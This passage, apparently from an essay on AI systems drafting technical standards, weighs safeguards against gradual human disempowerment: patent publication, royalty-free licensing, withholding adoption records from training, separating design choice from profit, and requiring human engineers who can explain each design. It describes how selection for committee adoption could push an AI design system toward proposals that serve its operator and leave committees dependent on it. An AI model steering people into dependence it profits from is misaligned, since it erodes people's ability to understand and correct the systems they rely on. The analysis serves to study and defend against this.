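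This is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer that pressure in one part of society undermines resistance in another. But standards work partly supports Jedlička. Rival companies forced IEEE to suspend the 802.20 group, and ESTA has banned AI from drafting and voting decisions. Such opposition depends on somebody seeing what they stand to lose, and a phone maker that will notice a royalty bill may still miss that the last employee who understood a code has retired.

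### Safeguards and their costs

An operator or a standards body could block the argument at several points, but each measure has costs.

An operator can prevent new patent rights by publishing every design before anyone applies for a patent on it. US law allows inventors to apply up to a year after they publish, so the operator would also have to promise not to apply there. It would lose its licence income, which may have been the reason for building the system, and competitors could still pursue earlier applications and patent later improvements.

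Under royalty-free licensing, the operator charges nothing for its patents but keeps them, perhaps to use against a company that sues it. It gives up the same income as it would by publishing, and also has to pay for the patents. Its promise does not bind anyone else who owns a patent on the standard. Neither publication nor free licensing prevents a committee from becoming dependent on the operator. Both could make this more likely, because a committee is more likely to adopt a free design and may only later discover that it needs the operator's help to change the design.

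Keeping adoption records out of training makes it harder for the system to learn what committees like. But the records also contain useful engineering information, such as warnings that a design will not work with older meters. Operators could rewrite these warnings as technical requirements and leave out who objected, but that takes skilled people and loses some information. Even without the records, discarding versions of the system whose proposals fail still selects for adoption.

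Another measure is to separate the people who choose designs from those who profit from them. Engineers whose pay does not depend on royalties could choose designs based on test results, before the licensing department sees the designs. If this weakened the link between adoption and the operator's patents, it would slow the drift in the earlier selection calculation.

Separating the two groups would make the firm give up some designs that were nearly as good and much more profitable, and a small firm may not have enough staff for both groups. Even in a large firm, the engineers know that royalties pay for their jobs. Outsiders would find it hard to check the separation, and separation would not change the interests of the committee's own members.

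Dependence requires a different measure, a named engineer who can explain each design. STOC has introduced something similar for research papers. Its *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and makes them responsible for the submission. Its *Author Video Instructions* also require a 20- to 30-minute talk on the main ideas and difficulties, with at least one author visible on screen. AI may help prepare the slides but may not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

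Other conferences are also holding people responsible for work that AI helped produce. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has dropped its ban on AI-generated text for 2027 but still requires human authors who take full responsibility.

Explanations take time to prepare and check. Watching every STOC video once would take 555 to 833 hours, and reviewers do not have to watch them. A strict rule would also delay or exclude designs that work well but nobody yet understands, which might include some of the best. For a safety device, a committee might reasonably prefer a slightly worse design that its members can repair.

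An engineer can also rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote for her. A committee could test her understanding by changing a requirement, such as the length of a message, and asking her to adapt the design without the system's help. She may leave the company before the standard next needs changing, so the committee would also want at least one engineer from another company to pass the same test.
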